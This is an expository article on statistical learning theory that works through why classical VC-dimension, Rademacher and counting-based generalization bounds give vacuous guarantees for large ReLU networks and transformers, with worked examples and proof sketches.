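# Why VC-dimension and norm-based generalization bounds are vacuous for deep networks

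## What a generalization bound promises and when it is vacuous

In statistical learning theory, a generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Such theorems have been proved since the 1970s, and they give usable guarantees for small models, such as a linear classifier with a few dozen weights. For deep neural networks, the classical bounds are correct but too loose to be useful. A network may misclassify 2% of new images while the bound guarantees only that its error is below some number above 100%.

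The two main families of generalization bounds are based on VC-dimension, roughly the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way, and on norms, which measure the size of the model's weights. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) traces the puzzle of why large networks generalize to work by Peter Bartlett and Leo Breiman in the 1990s. It became a central question in the field two decades later, when networks with far more weights than training examples turned out to predict well. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, calls this the generalization paradox.

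### Errors, gaps and networks

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a label. Its training set has n examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and the theory assumes that they are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The training error is the fraction of the n examples that the classifier mislabels. The true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. Nobody can compute the gap exactly, because the distribution is unknown.

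A generalization bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and error on new data is at most ε". The probability is over the random draw of the training set, so with δ = 0.05, the gap exceeds ε for at most one training set in twenty. The bound does not apply if the new data come from a different distribution, such as photographs from another kind of camera.

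The models here are ReLU networks, which compute

f(x) = A_L σ(A_{L−1} σ( … σ(A_1 x) … )).

Each A_i is a matrix of weights, and σ replaces every negative entry of a vector with zero. L is the number of layers, counted as weight matrices, h is the width of the hidden layers, and W is the total number of weights. The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. With d input numbers and K classes, W = dh + (L−2)h² + Kh, ignoring constant offsets. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset (d = 784, K = 10), a network with L = 3 and h = 680 has 1,002,320 weights, and MNIST has n = 60,000 training images. The hypothesis class H is the set of all functions that such a network can compute with some choice of weights, and training picks one of them.

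### One function, and then many

Take a single function f that someone wrote down before seeing any data. On each example f is either wrong (1) or right (0), so its training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones whose mean is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays:

P(|training error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

To prove this, let Z be the error on one example minus its mean. Because the error lies between 0 and 1, the expected value of exp(sZ) is at most exp(s²/8) for every s. The examples are independent, so we can multiply n of these bounds together. Markov's inequality then shows that the average deviation reaches t with probability at most exp(ns²/8 − snt). Choosing s = 4t minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nt²). The factor of 2 in front covers deviations in the other direction.

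Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a limit of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.0055, or about half a percentage point. The limit does not depend on the number of weights in f, so it would be the same if f had a billion.

A guarantee for a predictor chosen before seeing the data does not cover a trained network, because the network's weights depend on the same examples that measure its error. Consider ten tosses of a fair coin and the 1,024 possible sequences of ten guesses. A sequence written down before the tosses will probably be wrong about half the time. But exactly one of the 1,024 is right on all ten tosses, and a learner who picks it afterwards has a training error of 0 and a true error of 1/2.

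Nagarajan explains the flaw using unlucky training sets. For each function, some training sets give a misleading training error. Hoeffding's inequality shows that these sets are rare for each function separately, but it doesn't identify them. So every training set could still be unlucky for the function learned from it, and this is close to what happens in the coin example.

The repair is to demand that no function in the class misleads. If H contains |H| functions, the probability that at least one of them has a gap of t or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|H| exp(−2nt²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ gives

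gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)), for every function in H at once.

The bound holds for every hypothesis in the class, so it holds for whichever one training returns, whatever the procedure. In the coin example, with |H| = 1,024 and n = 10, the bound is 0.73 and the learner's actual gap is 0.5, so the bound is fairly tight. It becomes absurdly loose only when the class is enormous and the learner does not behave like the coin guesser.

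The ln|H| term in the bound accounts for choosing the function after seeing the data. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory (Zhao, 2026), interprets this term as a description length, since log₂|H| bits are enough to identify any one function in the class. Doubling the class adds one bit.

### A million weights

A computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits, so the finite-class bound applies directly to real networks. One million weights of 32 bits each allow 2^32,000,000 settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 2n = 120,000 and taking the square root gives 13.6, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The choice of δ has almost no effect, since ln(2/δ) is only 3.7 at 95% confidence, compared with 22.2 million for the other term.

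For n = 60,000 and 95% confidence, the size of the description needed to name a function in the class fixes the limit:

| Description of one function | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 32,000,000 bits (4 megabytes) | 13.6 |
| 1,000,000 bits (one bit per weight) | 2.4 |
| 173,000 bits (about 22 kilobytes) | 1.0 |
| 43,000 bits (5.4 kilobytes) | 0.5 |
| 427 bits (53 bytes) | 0.05 |

Rounding the weights more coarsely is not enough, because even at one bit per weight the bound is above 2. To bring it below 1, where it becomes informative, the class must contain only networks that can be described in 22 kilobytes, about 1/185 of the original file.

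Many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Correcting the count for this makes little difference. The two hidden layers of 680 units in the MNIST network have (680!)² rearrangements, which take about 11,000 bits off the 32 million. More data lowers the bound only slowly. For the million-weight class, it takes about 11 million examples to bring the bound below 1, and 4.4 billion to bring it to 5 percentage points.

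Deep networks often reach zero training error, but this doesn't help much either. A function with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1−ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). A union bound over such functions, which Zhao also derives, limits the true error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. This bound is tighter than the square-root formula only when it is below one half. In that range, a 5-point guarantee allows about 4,300 bits of description instead of 427. For the million-weight class, the bound is 370, which is worse than the square-root formula's 13.6.

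### Why not use a test set?

A held-out test set gives a guarantee much more easily. MNIST includes another 10,000 images not used in training. Because the trained network does not depend on these images, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. At 95% confidence, the error on the test images is within √(ln 40 / 20,000) = 0.0136 of the true error, or about 1.4 percentage points.

Even this figure is pessimistic for accurate models, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, an error rate of one half. If a network makes 100 mistakes on the 10,000 images, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on its true error with 95% confidence, while the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.2%.

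The guarantee weakens slowly as people use the same test images to choose among more models. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a guarantee for this case, provided that the set of candidate models does not depend on the held-out data. The set may depend on the training data in any way. The margin again depends on the logarithm of a count, here the number of candidates. By the finite-class formula, choosing the best of 1,000 candidates widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.3, and choosing among a billion widens it to 3.5.

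*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) follows the computer scientist John Langford in dividing bounds into test-set and train-set bounds. It gives the main drawback of test-set bounds as the loss of training data, since examples used for testing cannot be used for learning. This loss hurts when there are only a few hundred examples in all, and a test set of 100 still leaves an uncertainty of almost 14 percentage points. Even so, train-set bounds are not clearly better on small datasets. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared a leading family of train-set bounds with test-set bounds on synthetic one-dimensional problems, and the exact binomial test-set bound was the tightest.

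Train-set bounds for deep learning would hardly be worth the trouble if the aim were only to certify a network. Nagarajan writes that people want a bound to explain why a network generalizes, predict how well it will do, and suggest better training methods. A test set predicts performance very well but doesn't explain it, since the explanation would be that the network does well on unseen data because it did well on other unseen data. Nagarajan's rule is that "the explainer should have access to no more information than the learner". A bound that uses only the information available in training, and is still small, would have to identify some property of the network or the data that makes good performance on new data unsurprising.

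*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) draws the same contrast for language models, pointing out that a validation bound depends only on the validation error and the sample size. Two models with the same error on the same validation set therefore get the same bound, even if one is simple and the other has memorized half its training set.

It is less clear how small a bound has to be before it explains anything. Nagarajan argues that carelessly chosen constants can push the bound from a sound argument above 1, and that a more reasonable standard may be whether the bound changes with the generalization gap, for example by falling as the training set grows. By that standard a vacuous bound could still be informative, but this has to be shown case by case, with evidence that the bound and the gap change together.

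### Vacuous, trivial, loose, and small for the wrong reason

A bound on an error rate is vacuous when it is 1 or more, because an error rate can never exceed 1. The bound on test error is the training error plus the bound on the generalization gap, so a gap bound of 0.95 is vacuous when the training error is 0.1.

An error bound slightly below 1 is formally meaningful but practically trivial if blind guessing would satisfy it, and the error from guessing depends on the number of classes. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) compares published bounds for image classifiers, including an earlier method with bounds of 91.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet. Fashion-MNIST has ten equally common classes, so guessing gives 90% error, which the 91.6% bound does not exclude. The ImageNet bound is the better result despite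 being higher, because guessing among a thousand classes gives about 99.9% error, so a bound of 96.5% shows that the network learned something.

A loose bound is lower than the error rate of random guessing but far higher than the measured error. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a best error bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, when they used no held-out information. A standard network in *Generalization in Deep Learning* misclassified about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

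Their table also contains a CIFAR-10 bound of 16.6%, which illustrates a different problem. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, which gets looser the further training moves the model from a reference distribution, the prior. The prior must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound, but one can train a good prior on part of the training set and evaluate the bound on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues tested how much the PAC-Bayes machinery added to this method. They measured the error of the prior alone on the remaining data, applied Hoeffding's inequality, and got bounds as good as or better than those of earlier papers that used such priors. The tightness of those earlier bounds therefore came almost entirely from a held-out check. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, 2025) calls such bounds "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". They are valid and numerically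 small, but they do not explain why the network generalizes.

A vacuous bound also does not contradict the network's success. *Generalization in Deep Learning* emphasizes that theorems of this type guarantee a small gap for a small class, but they do not imply that a large class has a large gap on any particular problem.

### Uniform convergence and random signs

The finite-class bound is an example of uniform convergence. A class has uniform convergence when, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every function in it has a gap of at most ε at the same time. Equivalently, the largest gap in the class is at most ε with that probability. Hoeffding's inequality alone is weaker, because it shows that each function has a small gap on most training sets, but the exceptions may differ from one function to the next. Under uniform convergence, the same training sets work for every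 function, so on any of them a learner can choose whichever function it likes and the gap will be small. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that a learner needs only one side of this guarantee, the side on which the true error exceeds the training error.

Counting functions works only for finite classes. If we treat weights as real numbers, rather than the finite-precision numbers a computer stores, |H| is infinite and the union bound gives no finite bound. Two measures of complexity avoid this problem. VC-dimension is based on the number of labelings that a class can produce on a finite set of points, and Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit noise.

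To define it, suppose the functions in H output +1 or −1. Give each of the n inputs a random sign σ_i, by a fair coin toss, and find the function in H that matches the signs best. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average, over all coin tosses, of the best score:

R = E_σ [ max over f in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ].

As a small example, let H be the set of thresholds on a line, functions that answer −1 to the left of some cut and +1 to the right. On three points, moving the cut produces four patterns: +++, −++, −−+ and −−−. Of the eight equally likely rows of random signs, four match one of these patterns, and the best threshold scores 1. In the other four rows (++−, +−+, +−− and −+−), the best threshold agrees with two signs and misses one, scoring 1/3. The average is R = (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/3)/8 = 2/3. A class with just one function would have R = 0, because that function's score averages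 to zero over random signs. A class that can produce all eight patterns would have R = 1.

Random signs enter the proof through an imaginary second training set. The true error is unknown, so the proof replaces it by the error on a second sample of n examples from the same distribution. Swapping the i-th example of one sample with the i-th example of the other changes no probabilities, and a swap amounts to multiplying one term of the difference by −1. Hence the largest gap is, on average, no bigger than twice the class's ability to correlate with random signs. For plus-or-minus classifiers the complexity of the errors is half that of the outputs, so the factor 2 cancels. The theorem then reads, with probability at least 1 − δ,

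gap ≤ R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), for every function in H.

At n = 60,000 the last term is about 0.015, so whether the bound is useful depends mainly on R. At n = 3 the term is above 2, so the threshold example illustrates the complexity but doesn't give a usable guarantee. If a network can fit any assignment of signs to its training inputs, R equals 1 and the bound is vacuous, regardless of how the network performs on the correct labels.

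### Bounds on the class and bounds on the weights

The bounds so far give one number for the whole class. A network that learned a simple rule and a network that memorized noise get the same limit, provided they share an architecture. It is possible to do better without leaving the union bound, by spreading the failure probability δ unevenly. Before seeing the data, assign each function a share P(f), with shares that add up to at most 1, and allow f a failure probability of δP(f). Hoeffding's inequality then gives

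gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)), for every f in H at once.

Equal shares give the finite-class bound, up to the factor 2 inside the logarithm. With unequal shares, the limit depends on which function training returned, and a function with a large share gets a small limit even when H is infinite. The shares must not depend on the training set. Otherwise, one could give the whole share to the learned function and claim a gap near zero. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses this bound to argue that large networks are not especially mysterious. On his account, VC-dimension and Rademacher complexity penalize a model for every function it could have computed, whereas the weighted bound penalizes it only for the one it found.

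Another option is to shrink the class. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) review bounds that take the largest gap only over the weight settings that training passes through, in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*. That set depends on the data, so the bound needs an extra term for the strength of the dependence, and they describe this term as intractable for the optimizers used in practice.

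Norm-based bounds can depend on the learned weights because of the same uneven division of δ. For each positive integer B, a theorem bounds the gap of all networks whose weights have norm at most B. Giving the B-th theorem a failure probability of δ/(B(B+1)) makes all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, because these shares add up to δ. After training, one measures the norm of the weights and uses the smallest B that covers it. The resulting bound varies from network to network, but it holds for all networks simultaneously on the same training set, so it is still a uniform convergence bound.

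## The VC-dimension of ReLU networks

Even an infinite hypothesis class produces only finitely many labelings of a finite set of inputs, and two functions that label every input alike can count as one. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed this idea into a general theory in 1971. The theory applies to classifiers with two labels, so the networks here have a single output, and the label is + if that output is positive and − otherwise.

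### Shattering, with lines in the plane

The growth function Π(m) of a hypothesis class is the largest number of labelings that its functions can produce on m inputs, over all choices of the inputs. A class shatters a set of m inputs if it can produce all 2^m labelings of that set. The VC-dimension D is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters sets of every size.

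The class of straight lines in the plane, each with a + side and a − side, shatters three points at the corners of a triangle, meaning that lines can give the points every possible labeling. A line that misses the triangle gives all three points the same label, + or −. A line that cuts off one corner gives that corner one label and the other two the opposite one. That makes 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 labelings, which is all 2³ of them.

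Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle that the others form, no line can label it − and the other three +, because a half-plane that contains the corners also contains the inside. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. So D = 3. Lines also cannot shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from both its neighbours. This does not lower D, which requires only one shattered set of three.

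Once m exceeds the VC-dimension D, the growth function Π(m) falls increasingly far below 2^m. For lines it equals m² − m + 2, which gives 14 of the 16 possible labelings for four points, 92 of 1,024 for ten, and 9,902 of about 10^30 for a hundred. Sauer's lemma shows that in every class with finite VC-dimension, Π(m) is at most (em/D)^D for m ≥ D, so it grows no faster than a power of m.

A line has three weights (two for its direction and one for its offset) and a VC-dimension of three. For purely affine networks, the number of weights is an upper bound on the VC-dimension, as Koiran and Sontag point out in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*. In general, though, the VC-dimension can exceed the number of weights. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites the textbook example of functions that label x by the sign of sin(ax), which have one weight,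 a, and infinite VC-dimension.

For example, suppose we want the sign of sin(ax) to give the points 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 the labels +, −, +. Setting a = 5π works, since sin(5π/2) = 1, sin(5π/4) = −0.71 and sin(5π/8) = 0.92. For any labels on the m points 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2^m, we can set a = π(1 + the sum of 2^j over every j whose point 1/2^j should get a −). The binary digits of a/π encode the labels, and the sine function decodes them. ReLU networks can do something similar, but they need more layers.

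### The VC generalization bound

A class that produces N different labelings of the n training inputs has a Rademacher complexity of at most √(2 ln N / n). The proof applies the exponential argument behind Hoeffding's inequality to N sums at once. Since N is at most Π(n), Sauer's lemma and the Rademacher theorem together give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for n ≥ D,

gap ≤ √(2D ln(en/D)/n) + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), for every function in H at once.

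For lines in the plane with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.033 + 0.015, or just under 5 percentage points. The term containing D depends only on D/n and reaches 1 when D is about 19% of n, so the bound is vacuous unless there are more than five training examples per unit of VC-dimension.

A better proof could improve the constants but could not remove the dependence on D/n. Suppose a class shatters some set of 10n points, and the data are drawn uniformly from those points, with any labels. A training set of n examples covers at most a tenth of the points. Because the set is shattered, the class contains a function that is right on every training point and wrong on every other point, so its training error is 0 and its true error is at least 0.9. Any theorem that holds for all distributions and all functions in the class must allow for this function and this distribution.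 The VC-dimension has no bearing on whether training would ever return such a function or whether real images resemble such a distribution.

### How large the VC-dimension is

Nick Harvey, Christopher Liaw and Abbas Mehrabian nearly settled the VC-dimension of ReLU networks in a 2017 conference paper. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) give the full proofs and a refined upper bound in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. The VC-dimension of any network with W weights (including biases) and L layers is at most of order W·L·log W. For every W and L with W sufficiently larger than L, some network has VC-dimension at least of order W·L·log(W/L). In terms of W and the number U of nonlinear units, the largest possible VC-dimension is exactly of order W·U. These results hold for any piecewise linear activation function with a fixed number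 of pieces.

The two expressions with L differ only inside the logarithm. If L is below W^0.99, as in any practical network, they have the same order. When L is proportional to W, an older result closes the gap, so the order of the VC-dimension remains uncertain only in a narrow band of extremely deep and thin networks.

Before this work, the best upper bounds were of order W², from Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum in 1995, and of order WL² + WL log W, from Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*. The best lower bounds were W log W, from Wolfgang Maass in 1994, and WL, also from Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov. The new upper bound is mainly an improvement for deep networks, because WL² is no larger than WL log W when L is below log W.

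### The upper bound: cutting up weight space

The proof fixes m inputs x_1, …, x_m and counts the different ways the network can label them as its W weights range over all real values. If the network shatters the m inputs, this count is 2^m, so an upper bound on the count that grows more slowly than 2^m also bounds m.

For example, let f(x) = w_3 σ(w_1 x) + w_4 σ(w_2 x) be a network with two hidden units, and fix the input x = 1. The signs of w_1 and w_2 decide which units are on, which divides weight space into four regions where the output is 0, w_1w_3, w_2w_4 or w_1w_3 + w_2w_4. The output has kinks where the regions meet, but inside each region it is a polynomial of degree at most 2.

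The general proof builds such regions layer by layer. Write k_i for the number of units in layer i.

In layer 1, the sum that enters a unit is a linear function of that unit's weights, because the inputs are fixed. With k_1 units and m inputs, there are m·k_1 such functions. Weight settings that give these functions the same signs form a group, and all settings in a group turn on the same layer-1 units for each input.

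The number of groups follows from a lemma of Hugh Warren from 1968. In the form that Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues use, P polynomials of degree at most q in v variables, with v no larger than P, have at most

2(2ePq/v)^v

different sign patterns. With one variable it is easy to see why the number is small. A polynomial of degree q has at most q roots, so P of them have at most Pq roots and cut the line into at most Pq + 1 intervals. With more variables, surfaces take the place of roots, and the lemma counts the connected pieces of space between them. The important feature is that P appears only as a base with exponent v, whereas P independent signs would have 2^P patterns.

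Within one region from layer 1, every first-layer output is either zero or a fixed linear function of the weights. A second-layer unit multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so its incoming sum is a polynomial of degree 2. Applying Warren's lemma again, now to m·k_2 polynomials, splits each region into smaller ones in which the second layer's on/off pattern is also constant. The same step repeats for each later layer, and the incoming sums in layer i are polynomials of degree at most i in the V_i weights of layers 1 to i. The last layer has one unit, whose sign is the label.

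Each layer multiplies the number of regions by its own factor, so

Π(m) ≤ the product over i = 1, …, L of 2(2e · m · k_i · i / V_i)^(V_i).

The exponents add up to S = V_1 + V_2 + … + V_L. Each V_i is at most W, so S is at most LW, and this is where depth enters the bound. Combining the factors with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives Π(m) ≤ 2^L (2eRm/S)^S, where R = k_1 + 2k_2 + … + Lk_L. If the network shatters the m inputs, the left side is 2^m, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

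m ≤ L + S log₂(2eRm/S).

Here m appears on both sides, but on the right only inside a logarithm, so it cannot run away. Solving for m gives

D ≤ L + S log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)),

which is of order WL log W, since R is at most L times the number of units.

The method gives the correct growth rate but loose constants. For example, a classifier that separates points in the plane with a line is a one-layer network with three weights. By Warren's lemma, it can label m points in at most 2(2em/3)³ ways, a bound that first drops below 2^m at m = 16. The argument therefore proves that D ≤ 15, but the true value is 3.

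To get the bound in terms of U, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues instead write the label as a single logical formula that covers every possible on/off state of the U units. For ReLU units, this formula contains fewer than 2 · 3^U polynomial inequalities. A theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum bounds the VC-dimension of such a formula by 2W times the logarithm of roughly the number of inequalities times their degree. The logarithm of 3^U is proportional to U, so the bound grows as W·U.

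### The lower bound: storing labels in digits

The proof that a network can have a VC-dimension this large gives a set of inputs and, for every labeling of them, weights that produce it. The construction stores the labels in the binary digits of a few weights and uses the remaining layers to read them out, a technique called bit extraction.

Suppose the network stores N numbers a_1, …, a_N, each with M binary digits, and let b_ij be digit j of a_i. Each input (i, j) is a pair of one-hot vectors u and v. The vector u has length N, and its 1 in place i selects the number a_i. The vector v has length M, and its 1 in place j selects digit j. If the network outputs b_ij on input (i, j), then we can produce any labeling of the N·M inputs by setting the digits equal to the labels, so the network shatters all N·M points.

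With N = 2 and M = 3 there are six points. Suppose we want these labels, with 1 for + and 0 for −:

| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a_1 = 0.101 in binary = 5/8 |
| i = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | a_2 = 0.011 in binary = 3/8 |

Each stored number can take eight values (0, 1/8, …, 7/8), so the pair has 8 × 8 = 64 settings, one for each of the 2^6 labelings.

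On input (1, 3), the first layer computes a_1u_1 + a_2u_2, which is 5/8. The next layers extract its binary digits one at a time. Since 5/8 is at least 1/2, the first digit is 1. Doubling 5/8 and subtracting that digit leaves 1/4, which is below 1/2, so the second digit is 0. Doubling and subtracting again leaves 1/2, so the third digit is 1. The final layers compute σ(v_j + b_1j − 1) for each j and add the results. A term is 1 only if the input selects digit j and that digit is 1, so the output here is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and the label is +, which matches the table.

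Two ReLU units can make the comparison with 1/2 without a step function. Every value of c that occurs is a multiple of 1/8, and σ(8c − 3) − σ(8c − 4) is 0 for every c up to 3/8 and 1 for every c from 1/2 upwards. For M digits the slope has to be 2^M, so the construction uses very large weights. VC-dimension places no limit on the size of the weights, so the construction is still allowed.

The product WL comes from the number of layers and weights needed. Extracting each digit takes a constant number of layers and weights, and each additional stored number takes one more weight. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov extracted one digit at a time, using 2M layers and 10M + N − 7 weights. With M about L/2, at least W/2 weights are left for stored numbers if W is at least 10L − 14, so the VC-dimension is at least about (L/2)(W/2).

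### Extracting r digits at a time

The logarithm comes from using width to save depth. The first r binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 depend only on which of 2^r equal intervals it lies in. In the example, 5/8 lies in the interval from 5/8 up to 6/8, so its first three digits are 101. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues place 2^r five-unit networks side by side, each testing for one interval. Each digit is the sum of the tests for the intervals where that digit is 1. Subtracting the integer formed by the r digits from 2^r times the number leaves the remainder for the next block.

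One block has five layers whatever the value of r, and it costs about (11 + r)2^r weights. To extract M digits takes M/r blocks and thus about 5M/r layers, which is r times fewer than with single digits. The price in weights grows exponentially with r, so r has to be modest. The authors choose r = ½ log₂(W/L), which makes 2^r equal to √(W/L). Then L layers are enough for M = rL/8 digits, and the blocks together use a number of weights of order r√(WL), a small part of W when W is much larger than L. Nearly all W weights remain free to be stored numbers, and N·M comes to about

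W · L · log₂(W/L) / 16.

Larger blocks would not take bit extraction any further. The last binary digit of an integer between 0 and 2^M − 1 alternates between 0 and 1 as the integer increases, switching 2^M − 1 times. A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function, and Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues show that W weights in L layers can produce enough pieces to follow all these switches only if M is at most L log₂(26W/L).

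The lower bound guarantees only that some architecture with W weights and L layers has a VC-dimension that large. The proof uses an unusual architecture in which nearly all the weights feed one unit in the first layer. An ordinary fully connected network with the same W and L obeys the upper bound, but the theorem does not establish whether its VC-dimension reaches the lower bound. The theorem also assumes that weights are exact real numbers. A network with W 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^(32W) functions, and shattering d points requires 2^d functions, so its VC-dimension is at most 32W, regardless of depth.

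### Why depth matters for ReLU units but not for step units

A step unit outputs 1 if its incoming sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks of step units have a VC-dimension of at most order W log W, with no factor of L. In the region-counting proof, once we fix the region for layer 1, every first-layer output is a constant, 0 or 1, so the polynomials for layer 2 contain only that layer's own weights. Each weight therefore counts once, in its own layer, and the exponents add up to W.

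In a ReLU network, a unit that is on outputs the value of its sum. A small change to a first-layer weight therefore changes the inputs to every later layer and can switch units on or off there, even if it switches none in the first layer, so the same weight counts again in every later layer. Bit extraction relies on this by passing a single real number through the network, with each block extracting a few more labels from it, whereas a step unit would reduce the number to one bit at the start.

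A network with W weights has a VC-dimension of at most W if all its units are linear, and of order W log W if they are all step units. Koiran and Sontag showed that a network mixing the two can reach order W², because the linear units let it pass real numbers between layers. The number of layers in their network grows with W.

The upper bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues replaces L with the effective depth, S/W. A weight in layer i counts L − i + 1 times in S, once for its own layer and once for each later one, so the effective depth is the average of these counts. It is close to 1 if nearly all weights are near the output, and close to L if they are near the input. For the three-layer MNIST network with 680 hidden units per layer, it is about 2.5. Weights near the input thus contribute more to the bound, which fits the lower-bound construction, where the stored numbers are in the first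 layer.

With activations that have curved pieces, such as x² for positive x, the degree of the polynomials can double with every layer. Warren's lemma contains the logarithm of the degree, which becomes proportional to L, so the upper bound rises further, to order WL² + WL log W.

*A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) uses these differences to bound approximation error from below. For a rich enough set of target functions, the worst-case error of a ReLU network can shrink no faster than some power of 1/(WL), up to logarithms. The same limit holds for step networks with W in place of WL.

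### Sigmoid units

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the standard activation before ReLU, is smooth, so there are no regions in which the output becomes a polynomial. In *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, Karpinski and Macintyre gave the first bound polynomial in the size of the network. They kept Warren's strategy of counting connected pieces of weight space but replaced the polynomials with equations that also contain exponentials. Askold Khovanskii had found a limit on the number of pieces for such equations, and the logarithm of this limit grows with the square of the number of exponentials. The argument needs up to W equations, each with one exponential per unit, so there are about WU exponentials and the VC-dimension is at most of order W²U². In terms of weights alone, this can be as large as W⁴.

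The best lower bound is still W², from Koiran and Sontag, and the gap between it and the fourth-power upper bound has been open since the 1990s. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) attributes the larger upper bounds for such activations to current limits of the mathematics, not to a proven difference in capacity. Outside learning theory, the weak upper bound limits what can be proved about network size. A network that can pick out any one of N stored bits has a VC-dimension of at least N, so a fourth-power bound implies only that its size is at least about N^(1/4). *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this was the best earlier result for sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights, and raises it to N/log N for networks of depth two.

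The table collects the orders of growth for the different activations. Each lower bound holds for some architecture of the given size.

| Activation | VC-dimension at most | VC-dimension at least |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | W | W for a single unit |
| Step | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | WL² + WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
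| Sigmoid | W²U² | W² |
| Sine | infinite | infinite, with one weight |

### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of T items, such as words. Their ordinary layers are interleaved with attention layers, which compute a score at each position for every position it has access to, then use these scores to take a weighted average of the contents of those positions. The number of learned weights does not depend on T, so the VC-dimension might not depend on T either.

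The VC-dimension of a transformer grows slightly with the sequence length T if attention is "hard", meaning that each position copies from whichever position has the highest score. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove an upper bound of order WL log(TW) and a lower bound of order WL log(TW/L) for such transformers with ReLU layers. Their upper bound extends the region-counting proof. Once we know which of any two scores is larger, we know where each position copies from, and the output is again a polynomial in the weights. An attention head adds at most about T³ comparisons for each input sequence. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so they add a term proportional to log T.

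The lower-bound construction uses attention to read out labels faster. The input sequence lists all possible rows of B labels, where B is about log₂ T, and the weights store the address of the correct row. One attention step then fetches all B labels at once, so the list replaces the 2^r interval tests. For T = 1,025, this gives ten labels per layer.

Real transformers use softmax attention, which computes averages with exponentials, so it presents the same difficulty as sigmoid units. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Karpinski and Macintyre's method to softmax attention and finds that a transformer of fixed size has a VC-dimension of at most order T⁴, where T is the length of the text. Each pair of positions contributes an exponential, which makes about T² of them, and Khovanskii's limit squares that number. The paper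 also constructs transformers whose VC-dimension grows in proportion to T. This lower bound is not directly comparable with that of Yang and colleagues, because the construction changes the positional encoding (the numbers that mark each item's place in the sequence) from one function to the next, while Yang and colleagues keep it fixed. With the T⁴ bound, the VC theorem limits the gap to order T²/√n, up to logarithms, so the number of training examples needed to guarantee a given gap grows as T⁴.

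The VC-dimension is certainly finite. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove this for every network of fixed size built from standard layers, including softmax attention at a fixed sequence length, with no limit on the size of the weights. Their proof requires the functions involved to be "tame", meaning that any set of real numbers definable from them consists of finitely many points and intervals. The sine function over the whole real line is not tame because it has infinitely many separate zeros. The theorem gives no usable value for the VC-dimension, and Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finiteness is too coarse to distinguish standard architectures.

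## VC bounds in numbers, and the random-label experiments

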